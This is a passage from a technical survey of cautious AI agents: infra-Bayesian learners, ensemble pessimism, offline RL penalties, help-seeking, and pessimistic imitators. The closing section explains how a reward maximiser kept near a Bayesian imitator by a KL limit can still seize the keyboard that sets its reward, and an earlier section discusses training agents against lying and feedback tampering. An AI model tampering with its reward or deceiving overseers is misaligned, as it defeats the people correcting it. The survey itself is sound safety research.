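The offset depends on what the agent would have done on the other branch. In Appel and Kosoy's example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then names a side. The first environment gives a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up. The second gives 0.5 on tails whatever the agent says, but on heads it gives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent ignores the other branch, both answers have a worst case of 0. If it would have said "tails" on tails, the offsets are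 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second, so saying "tails" now guarantees an expected reward of 0.5 over both branches, while "heads" guarantees only 0.25. If it would have said "heads" on tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25, and "heads" is the better answer, guaranteeing 0.25 against 0 for "tails". An agent with a long future must therefore work out its plans for many situations that never arise.

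Consistency also has a drawback for a designer who cares mainly about disasters. The dispatcher's robot drives onto a lake that may be open water, because if the coin had landed heads, it would have done well with the boat on an open lake. This is sensible over a long series of tosses with modest stakes, but much less so if the robot sinks. Cohen and Hutter's safety proof relies on a disastrous action having a worst-case value of 0, and an offset can raise that value above that of a safe action.

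### What a learner can guarantee

An agent with loose hypotheses still has to learn which of them is true. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies this for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms. In each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm, and it may base its choice on the whole history.

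One of her examples is a set of traffic lights on the roads to a beach and a cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split between beach and cinema shifts unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split, whereas an ordinary bandit model would also need a fixed distribution for the split.

Regret here is the shortfall from the best *guaranteed* reward. If V* is the highest lower expectation that any arm has under the true hypothesis, the regret after N rounds is N × V* minus the expected total reward. Kosoy proved that her algorithm's regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round is about ten times smaller after a million rounds than after 10,000. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, which may be infinite.

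The proof assumes that each credal set constrains only the average outcome, and does so through linear equations. It also assumes that the reward is a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too sharply, and that a limited number of parameters describe all the hypotheses in a suitably linear way. The requirement of equations is restrictive. Kosoy found that good regret bounds are often impossible when the reward is the only feedback and the hypotheses are inequalities, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.7". The two hypotheses about the ice were inequalities of this kind.

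Her algorithm is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic in choosing between them. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one with the highest guaranteed value, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results narrow the choice. At the lake, it would first assume the ice is firm and drive across. This does little harm in a bandit, because the same options are available in the next round.

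Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* to robust Markov decision processes that restart after every episode. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the regret after T episodes is at most on the order of H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithms. For ten steps, ten states and two actions, this bound averages about 0.45 per episode over a million episodes and 0.045 over a hundred million, on a scale where the reward that can be guaranteed in an episode is at most 1.

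Several loose hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner then does at least about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. But its forecasts can still be too high. If the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is actually 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but never conflicts with the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy's forecasting method works like a prediction market with one bettor per hypothesis, and they added a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the forecasts exceed the rewards.

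Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a class of bandits in which the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and the reward and constraints are linear. Their bound originally grew like T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. For a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes.

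These results weaken the realisability assumption but don't remove it, since one of the hypotheses still has to be true. A designer can ensure this by adding a hypothesis that allows everything, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible reward. The usual alternative, agnostic learning, assumes nothing about the environment and tries to match the best strategy in some class. Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning this usually needs an infeasible amount of data.

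None of the three regret results covers traps, because a bandit offers the same choices every round and an episodic process returns to its start. Kosoy's delegative agent handles traps with an advisor's help, but its hypotheses are exact and one of them must be true.

### Two small experiments

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The learner handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states. In a check on four ordinary two-armed bandits, it behaved identically to a Bayesian agent when given a single measure.

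In the first experiment, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change arbitrarily at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because its lowest possible payout probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1. Aryal and colleagues compared this agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain that each probability was at a particular end of its range, and some of those pull arm 1. They add that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2. The comparison therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, which nobody disputes, and gives no reason to expect a sensible prior to do badly. The infra-Bayesian agent also never learns in this experiment. If the payout probabilities stayed at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, it would keep pulling arm 2 and its expected regret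 would grow by 0.3 at every step.

The second experiment has a trap. One arm pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and takes the worst case over safe and risky worlds, though it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better. The results for agents that always take the action with the highest value were:

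| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Share of runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent kept pulling the trapped arm until it caused a catastrophe. Having the agent choose arms by Thompson sampling hardly helped, and the catastrophe rate was still 0.645. With the right prior, the Bayesian agent was as safe as the infra-Bayesian one in risky worlds and did far better in safe ones.

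The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm. If so, a median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds means that the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Like the robot that never tries the ice, it never collected evidence that the better arm was safe. The better arm's average value is 0.7 minus 10 times the probability of a risky world, which falls below the worse arm's 0.3 once that probability exceeds 4%. A Bayesian agent therefore had to be quite sure the world was safe to fall into the trap.

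A test this small can show that the update rule runs, and it measures both kinds of mistake in one artificial case. It involves no multi-step planning, and Aryal and colleagues chose the hypotheses by hand. The Bayesian agent that did badly had the true world on its list but gave it too little weight, so the test doesn't cover missing models either. Cohen and Hutter's rule also addresses the problem of too little weight. With the same wrong prior, a β of 0.995 would keep the risky models in the set, while a β of 0.95 would leave them out.

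### Where the caution comes from

Cohen and Hutter's agent builds its set from exact world-models, and it becomes less pessimistic about familiar actions as those models come to agree. In infra-Bayesianism the set is part of the hypothesis, so someone has to specify it, or at least the class it comes from. Evidence shifts weight between hypotheses, but if a true hypothesis allows the split between beach and cinema to change every day, it will still allow this after a lifetime of data. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore the better design when part of the world really is unpredictable, but not when the agent could have learned a fixed fact.

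Nothing in the infra-Bayesian formalism makes an agent wary of new events. If the ice holds under every distribution in every hypothesis, the agent will cross. Cohen and Hutter's agent would also cross if its list didn't automatically contain the disaster variants.

A designer could put those variants into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis. Models inside a set need no weight, so a β of 0.999999 would not be needed to keep them in. But then nothing would exclude absurd variants, such as the model in which all reward ends at the next step whatever the agent does, and every action would look worthless. The designer would again have to choose by hand which events to include. Giving each variant its own hypothesis and prior weight avoids that choice, but the agent averages across hypotheses. A disaster with a weight of one in a million then lowers an action's value by at most a millionth, which is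 too little to stop the robot from trying the ice.

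## Approximations in trained neural networks

Training a neural network produces a single model, without alternative models or posterior probabilities. Researchers can't compute an exact posterior over networks that process images or control robots, so they usually train an ensemble of networks on the same data, each with different random initial weights and a different ordering of the examples. They treat each network as a rough sample from the posterior. The networks tend to make similar predictions on familiar inputs but extrapolate differently on unfamiliar ones, so researchers use their disagreement as a proxy for the agent's uncertainty.

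The networks in an ensemble can all make the same mistake because they share an architecture, a training method and a dataset. If a hundred networks all predict that the ice will hold, the lowest prediction is about the same as the average, so taking the worst case changes almost nothing. Cohen and Hutter's list of world-models includes disaster variants, in which reward ends as soon as some new event happens, because a program can describe them. Ordinary training doesn't favour such predictions, and a larger ensemble won't help if training never produces a network that makes them.

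### Digits, clothes and an eleventh action

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ensemble can make an agent careful in situations it never met in training. Their agent receives rewards only while it learns, so it can't find out by trial how to act in a new situation.

In the first task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten actions name the digits and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh always gives 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters. The sensible response to a picture of a boot is the eleventh action. The researchers interpret this action as asking for help, but the agent is given only its number.

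A greedy agent, which picks the action that a single network rates highest, chose the eleventh action for less than 2% of the clothing images. It picks that action only if the network rates all ten digits below 0.25, so one overrated digit is enough to prevent that choice.

An ensemble can do better because its networks agree about the eleventh action and disagree about the rest. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explained this agreement in an earlier version of the paper. Training commonly favours small weights. Because the eleventh action's reward never changes, the weights linking the image to the predicted reward for that action shrink towards 0, and a constant term settles at 0.25. Every network then predicts 0.25 for that action, even when the image is a boot.

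The agent turns this disagreement into a policy with an algorithm called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation. It repeats four steps:

1. It draws N networks at random from the ensemble.
2. It finds the k networks under which its current policy earns least, and averages their predicted rewards.
3. For each action, it adds to a running total how much more that action would have earned than the current policy.
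4. It forms a new policy that picks actions in proportion to their positive totals.

The researchers trained 2,000 networks, enough for 100 rounds with 20 networks each. When k equals N, the algorithm maximises the average. When k is 1 and N is large, it comes close to maximising the worst case. For values of k between 1 and N, it approximates conditional value at risk, so the share of networks that predict a disaster still matters. Suppose a share p of the networks give crossing the ice a value of 0, the rest give it 0.9, and the road is worth 0.6. With k = 1 and N = 20, crossing is worth 0.9 × (1 − p)²⁰ on average. That is 0.74 if p is 1%, so the robot crosses, and 0.11 if p is 10%, so it takes the road. The robot switches to the road when p reaches about 2%, whereas an agent that averages switches at 33%. Cohen and Hutter's agent would refuse to cross at any β of at least 0.99 if a model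 in which the ice breaks had a posterior weight of 1% or 10%.

At the most cautious setting, 1-of-20, the agent asked for help on 29% of the clothing images and about 6% of the letters when it planned one policy for all the new images together. When it planned for each image separately, it asked on 89% and 68%, or 46 and 69 times the greedy agent's rates. When planning for all the images together, the algorithm picks the networks that are worst for the whole collection, so a network's high predictions for coats can offset its low ones for boots. Planning for each image separately prevents this offsetting because the algorithm picks the networks that are worst for that image.

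Caution had little effect on performance on familiar images. All the policies classified between 96.9% and 99.4% of the test digits correctly, and even the two most cautious asked for help on fewer than 2% of them. The only letters on which the 1-of-20 policy didn't ask for help were those that resemble digits, such as o, s and z. The networks all classified an o as a 0, though no training example showed the reward for doing so. Because an ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs by disagreement among its networks, it may miss those that resemble familiar ones.

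### Caution without a help button

A programmer could solve the first task by making a novelty detector trigger the eleventh action, but the next task has no such action. Choosing digit a gives a reward of a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong. When an image is equally likely to be any digit, every choice has an expected reward of −0.1, but a wrong 0 gives −0.22 and a wrong 9 gives −1.22, so lower digits are safer. The more cautious policies chose lower digits when shown images of clothing. The effect was weaker for letters when one policy had to handle all the images.

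A third task restores the help action and adds a signal that shows whether help is available. Asking earns a reward of 0.05 if help is available and a penalty of 1.22 if it isn't. The cautious policies asked much more often than the others when help was available. When it wasn't, they never asked and named low digits instead.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also repeated the first task with noisy rewards and less training data. With 1% of the digits, or 600 images, lowering k produced no extra caution, because the networks hadn't learned that the eleventh action gives a steady reward. With 10%, the link between k and caution was stronger than with the full dataset. An agent that is unsure about everything has no reason to prefer the safe option, so cautious behaviour depends partly on knowing what is safe.

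The last task requires planning. A car drives along a two-lane road with a shoulder on each side. It can see two squares ahead but drive up to three squares per step, so at top speed it can hit an obstacle it hasn't seen. It earns 1 for every square it advances, loses 2 for every square off the road, and loses twice its speed when it hits an obstacle. Obstacles appear only on the shoulders in training, but can appear on the road in the test.

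Policies without caution nearly always drove at full speed. As the setting became more cautious, from 20-of-20 to 1-of-20, the car drove more slowly, hit obstacles less often and was moving more slowly when it did hit them. The method worked here because ordinary training happened to produce some networks that had generalised from collisions on the shoulder to collisions on the road, and the worst k tended to include these networks.

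All these experiments involve uncertainty only about reward. The effects of the car's actions are known exactly, and only the penalty for a collision is uncertain. The robot at the lake would likewise have to know whether the ice will break and be unsure only how bad that is. Mohammedalamen and colleagues proved that, under this restriction, the algorithm converges to a policy with the best k-of-N score, even in tasks that never end. They expect that handling uncertain transitions soundly would require policies that depend on the whole history. Their planner is also limited to small worlds, because it keeps a separate entry for every state and must compute a policy's value exactly to rank the networks.

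### Plants that nobody is watching

An agent may also be unable to observe its reward in part of its environment. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, studied a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet plant, and loses 0.2 for watering bare floor, but it observes these rewards only in the left half of the room. A single network that learned to predict reward in the left half also worked well in the right half, and the robot watered plants correctly in both.

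The same generalisation failed when the right half contained cacti. Watering a cactus reduces the reward by 1, but the robot never observed this penalty. It watered cacti about as often as ordinary plants, even though its input marked cacti with a different code.

To make the robot careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward networks and planned with the k-of-N algorithm. They put cacti in the left half too, and added unfamiliar plants to the right half. Each plant has three binary features, which are 110 for an ordinary plant and 011 for a cactus.

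| Plant | Waterings per episode, single network | Multiplied by, under 5-of-10 | Under 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, left half | 3.28 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Ordinary, right half | 4.13 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Unfamiliar, 100 | 4.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Unfamiliar, 111 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar, 010 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

On average, the single network watered type 100 almost as much as ordinary plants, perhaps because type 100's code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The amount varied widely, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. Worst-case planning cut the watering of type 100 by about four fifths and slightly increased the watering of ordinary plants. Moving from 5-of-10 to 1-of-10 made little further difference.

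This garden was easier than the one where the robot had overwatered the cacti, because the networks' training data now included plants that shouldn't be watered at all. If an ensemble were trained without any penalty for watering cacti, its networks might well all predict a reward for watering them, and then no choice of k and N would prevent the robot from doing so.

### Learning from a fixed record

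The largest body of work on pessimistic networks is in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as a log of another robot's actions, and can't try actions itself. If it plans with a model learned from the log, it tends to find plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Researchers call this model exploitation, and they mostly use pessimism to prevent it and so raise the agent's score, rather than to make the agent cautious.

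Many methods subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The constant λ sets the degree of caution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the uncertainty in such methods as typically the disagreement among an ensemble's predictions. *MOPO* (2020), an influential early method, instead has each network predict a distribution over the next state and reward, and sets the penalty to the largest spread that any network predicts. The penalty is therefore small when networks make confident but contradictory predictions, and large for a coin toss at known odds, even though there is nothing left to learn about it. The pessimistic agent would be cautious in the first case, because its world-models disagree, but not in the second, because they agree on the odds.

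Another approach weights the models instead of changing the reward. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) gives more weight to the models in which the current policy does badly. It uses Boltzmann weights, which in their standard form are proportional to e^(−V/τ), where V is the policy's value under a model and τ is a temperature. The weighted average of V is close to the plain average when τ is high and close to the minimum when τ is near 0.

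Suppose five networks value crossing the ice at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, each with a predicted spread of 0.05, and all agree that the road is worth 0.6. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.2, the rules give:

| Rule | Score for the ice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.68 | Ice |
| Average minus the largest predicted spread | 0.63 | Ice |
| Average minus the disagreement (standard deviation) | 0.34 | Road |
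| Average with Boltzmann weights | 0.05 | Road |
| Minimum | 0 | Road |

MOReL, also from 2020, builds a pessimistic model that discourages the agent from leaving the regions its data cover. If such a model ended all reward at the boundary, it would be a disaster variant for one event, the agent entering a region with little data. The designer would still need a reliable way to recognise that event.

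RAMBO, which Rigter and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a world-model to be the agent's adversary. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, set out the ideal that it approximates. The agent maximises its lowest value over every model whose average distance from the best-fitting one, measured on the data, is at most ξ. This is a true minimum over a set of models. RAMBO replaces the hard limit with a trade-off:

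maximise over π, minimise over models T: λ × V(π, T) − average log-probability of the data under T

The first term rewards the adversary for lowering the agent's value, and the second keeps it faithful to the data.

In practice the adversary had almost no influence. Qiao and colleagues note that the original work used a λ of 0.0003. They ran RAMBO with five values of λ on nine standard datasets. In the example they describe most fully, values of 0, 0.0003 and 0.005 gave similar estimates of the agent's future reward. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates fell to huge negative numbers, and at 0.1 training collapsed. This left little room for a value of λ at which the adversary had an effect without wrecking the training.

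Part of the problem is that the data constrain the model only in the situations they cover. For an untried action, the adversary can choose a model that predicts nearly anything, however contrived. Cohen and Hutter's prior weights keep most such contrived models out of the set.

Qiao and colleagues' replacement limits the adversary more tightly. For each recorded step, their model must predict a next state about as bad as the worst one within a distance ξ of the state that actually followed. If a drone ended a step two metres from a tree and ξ is half a metre, the model predicts an outcome roughly as bad as the worst position within half a metre of where the drone ended up. Their method clearly beat RAMBO and matched or beat other leading methods on several datasets. But it applies this pessimism only to recorded actions and relies on the network to generalise to untried ones, where a designer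 who fears unprecedented events most needs caution.

*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stays closer to the original minimum over world-models. Its method sets the policy first, then adapts the world-model, within a constraint, to lower that policy's return. The method outscored earlier ones on 12 noisy simulated-robot tasks and three tasks of controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor.

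High scores may not require pessimism. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) began *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* with a two-armed slot machine and a dataset that covers only the first arm, which pays out half the time. Predictions varied roughly ten times as much across their ensemble for the second arm as for the first. An agent with a large enough penalty for this uncertainty never pulled the second arm, however good it was. An agent that maximised average reward over the ensemble tried the second arm briefly, then kept whichever arm was better. Over 100 pulls, it did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the second arm was bad and much better when it was good.

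Their full system averages over an ensemble in the same way. Across 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. It usually simulates 64 to 512 steps ahead, far more than is common, so that its plans depend less on a rough estimate of the reward after the last simulated step. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps but only 8% after 256. The system still measures disagreement within the ensemble, but uses it to decide when a simulated future has become too unreliable to continue. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also abandons pessimism, arguing that uncertainty penalties stop an agent from using what its model has learned.

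These results measure average reward, mostly in simulations where a mistake loses some points. Pulling a bad arm, for example, loses one payout. If trying the second arm were like going onto the frozen lake, even a brief try could destroy the robot, so the success of the averaging agents is little evidence of whether pessimism prevents disasters.

### Asking for help too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how well a trained agent recognises when it needs a mentor. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training the coin is always at the far right, so the agent learns to run right. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it. The mentor was a second network trained on levels with the coin in random places.

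Under the first rule, the agent asked whenever its choice of action looked uncertain, for example when even its preferred action had a low probability. All five versions of this rule did better than never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it met the coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already gone wrong.

A program that checked for anomalies in the agent's internal features did better, but it only matched a rule that asked the mentor for help at random moments. The random rule clearly beat all five rules based on uncertain actions. Random requests bring in the mentor early in the level, when there is still time to reach the coin.

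To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves. A designer couldn't normally do this, because it requires knowing the new situations in advance. Both networks did far better than the other methods, and better than the mentor playing alone. The network that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that saw only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It asked mainly near ledges, where coins often were.

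Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Running right had always been enough in training, so the agent never learned to detect the coin. Their agent was a single network with no world-models, but the finding also matters for ensembles. If no network in an ensemble represents the coin, all of them will make the same predictions wherever it is, and taking the minimum over those predictions can't make the agent more cautious when the coin moves.

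### A pessimistic agent with a table of values

*How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes an attempt to build something closer to Cohen and Hutter's agent. Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke worked on it, with Cohen as their research mentor. To make the agent practical to run, they dropped world-models. For each state and action, their agent keeps a distribution over the action's value and judges the action by a low quantile of that distribution.

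In the ice example, the values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for crossing have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 20% quantile is 0.8, so the robot crosses, while the 5% quantile is 0, so it takes the road. The quantile therefore acts much like 1 − β. But the agent takes a quantile for each state and action separately, so it can combine low values that no single world-model predicts together. In this respect it is closer to the step-by-step planning algorithm than to the definition of the pessimistic agent.

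The team tested it on a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping off the edge meant a reward of 0 forever. The mentor moved at random but never off the edge. The agent came to outperform the mentor, stopped asking it for help and never fell. The 2020 theorems describe these behaviours, though the world was tiny and the mentor easy to beat. The project's code repository, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the version with a table of values as done, a neural-network version as in progress and a faithful implementation of the Bayesian agent as on hold.

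### An adversary that searches for the flaw

In *Safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen proposes training a network to find a world-model in which the agent gets little reward, because an ensemble would contain one only by chance. This adversary's world-model must predict the agent's past observations and rewards almost as well as the best model can, with a penalty for complexity. Within that limit, the adversary is trained to minimise the agent's reward. The agent trains in this world-model, then acts in the real world and collects more data, and the cycle repeats.

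The adversary's leeway takes the place of β. If the complexity penalty is the negative logarithm of a model's prior weight, then the adversary's loss on a model ν is

loss(ν) = −ln w(ν) − ln(probability that ν gave to the data)

A model whose loss is at most c above the lowest has a posterior weight of at least e^(−c) times the highest. A disaster variant that takes 20 extra bits to describe adds about 14 units of loss, and this difference stays the same however much data the agent collects, until the disaster happens. The limit on extra loss must therefore apply to the total loss. A limit of 0.001 per observation would allow the adversary 1,000 units after a million observations, enough to keep models that the data have almost ruled out.

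Cohen applies the design to lying. A designer supplies training data in which every lie receives the minimum reward. The most likely model may be one in which only detectable lies are punished, but a model in which all lies are punished also fits the data. The adversary can choose the second model, so the agent learns not to lie even when nobody would notice. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with feedback.

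He also argues that the design changes the problem of unfamiliar situations, because the agent can try new actions in the adversary's world and see the results. The CoinRun agent had no such practice. But the adversary's world can penalise only what its model represents, so the adversary would need features that training on past data alone may not supply.

The adversary must also find a world-model that gives the agent low reward and keep it. Once the agent has learned to avoid an action, punishing that action no longer lowers the agent's reward, so the complexity penalty favours dropping the punishment. The agent might then return to the action. Cohen reports no experiments with the design, and RAMBO, which trains a similar adversary with less emphasis on simple models, was hard to control.

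A small experiment suggests that the search itself is feasible. Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?*, trained a neural world-model of a U-shaped maze on 50,000 random moves. They then used gradient descent to search for a model that stayed statistically close to the original but made a worse route look better than the best one. The altered model had a passage through a wall and differed little elsewhere. When the original had been trained for 100 rounds on the data, the search succeeded within 165 steps. After 500 rounds of training, it took 1,506. The search should become harder as the agent's knowledge improves, since otherwise the agent would never become less cautious.

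Radji and Maillard wanted to guide exploration, and their search produced a model with a shortcut that didn't exist, whereas Cohen's adversary would have to find a model that predicts a catastrophe. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the closest such model. This is a serious gap in a safety argument, because a failed search doesn't rule out a simple, well-fitting model that predicts catastrophe.

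If the adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action, the agent can't act. Cohen suggests giving the agent data showing that some courses of action are fine, and making it pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. The agent could then treat far-fetched worries, such as a God who hates people taking ferries on Tuesdays, in the ordinary risk-neutral way. This would make it more useful, but the designer would again have to say in advance which dangers matter. Cohen adds that an agent hampered by too much pessimism would at least fail gracefully. This is a reasonable defence for a chatbot that declines to answer, but a weak one when inaction is dangerous, as it is for the robot that stays under the landslide.

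## The same caution applied to imitation and to predictions of harm

Worst-case reasoning over models can also apply to quantities other than reward. A program that imitates a person can assign each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns it. A program that screens another agent's actions can use the highest probability of harm that any plausible model predicts. Both are more direct than Cohen and Hutter's agent, which avoids a new event only because some world-model predicts no reward after it.

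### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, built such an imitator for environments that never restart. Earlier theory assumed restarts, which would mean replacing a self-driving car after every crash. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the imitator keeps a posterior over mentor-models. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ratios are 1, a third and a tenth, so α = 0.2 keeps two models and α = 0.05 keeps all three. A lower α makes the imitator more cautious, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent becomes more cautious as β rises.

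The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses what is left over to ask the mentor. Suppose a robot has two equally likely models of how its mentor chooses between the road and the ice:

| | Road | Ice | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor-model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
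| Mentor-model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Bayesian imitator | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If model A is correct, the Bayesian imitator drives onto the ice two and a half times as often as the mentor would. The pessimistic imitator does so unaided 10% of the time. It asks the mentor 30% of the time, and the mentor picks the ice in a tenth of those cases, which brings the total to 13%. In general, as long as the true model is in the set and the imitator asks with probability θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the mentor.

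If the true model has a prior weight of w, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, by the same martingale argument that protects the pessimistic agent. The imitator also asks less and less. If it has A actions, the expected sum of θ³ over its whole life is at most

s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

This is a finite bound, which Cohen and Hutter couldn't give for their agent's performance. An imitator has an easier task, because it doesn't have to learn how the world works. But the bound is very loose. With two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, s is 960 million, so the imitator could ask at each of its first 960 million steps without violating the bound.

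The imitator did far better in a toy example. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom wants four features to appear with particular probabilities. A client quits if the recommendations become strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities. The imitator had 531,441 mentor-models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴, for which s exceeds 10⁵⁰. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit.

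### Events the mentor rarely causes

The main safety result concerns any event that actions and observations over the first t steps can define, such as the ice breaking under the robot. Let p be the event's probability if the mentor makes every choice. Let q be its probability when the imitator is running and the true mentor-model stays in the set. Cohen and colleagues show that

q ≤ p × exp( (t² × s / q)^(1/3) )

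and solve this for q. The result requires that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who made a choice. As p tends to 0, so does q, and an event that the mentor would never cause has a q of exactly 0. The remaining risk is the chance, at most α/w, that the true model drops out of the set.

The formula is of little use for events that are rare but not extraordinarily improbable. With the settings above and 100 steps, the bound on q falls below 1 only if p is below about e^(−21,000). The factor of 1 + θ gives a better bound over short periods. It is never more than 2, so 100 steps can multiply an event's probability by at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the asking probabilities add up to at most 5, the multiplier is at most e⁵, or about 150. The protection therefore depends on how soon the imitator stops needing help, which the toy example suggests may be much sooner than the theorem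 guarantees.

### Staying close to an imitator

An imitator isn't designed to outperform its mentor. Developers of language models therefore often train a base policy to imitate human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward while limiting how far it moves from the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the agent's own behaviour, of

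ln( agent's probability of its actions / base policy's probability of them )

If the base policy gives a course of action a probability of 1%, an agent that always takes it has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is infinite if the base policy gives that course of action a probability of 0. If the mentor is the base policy, a limit of 10 nats would prevent the agent from always doing something that the mentor does less than once in 22,000 times.

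Cohen and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian imitation of the mentor. In a new situation the imitator can't rule much out, so it gives some probability to things the mentor would never do. If it gives a probability of one in a thousand to seizing the keyboard that sets the reward, the agent can seize the keyboard while diverging from the imitator by 6.9 nats, although its divergence from the mentor is infinite.

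Their Theorem 1 says how cheap such behaviour can be. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time, and take any level of utility v below the best achievable. Some policy then achieves more than v while its divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the agent's life, is less than about

K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d bits

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, U is the utility function, ξ is the probability the Bayesian mixture assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

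The proof uses variants much like the disaster variants in Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem. For every mentor-model, there is a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a policy with utility above v. If the switch takes k extra bits of code, the variants together keep at least a 2^(−k) share of the posterior, because no evidence before E can distinguish them from the originals. The imitator therefore gives the high-utility policy at least that probability, and an agent that adopts the policy diverges from the imitator by at most k bits. The pessimistic agent is safe because it plans for the worst variant of its world-models, whereas a reward maximiser held close to a Bayesian imitator can exploit the variant that suits it best.

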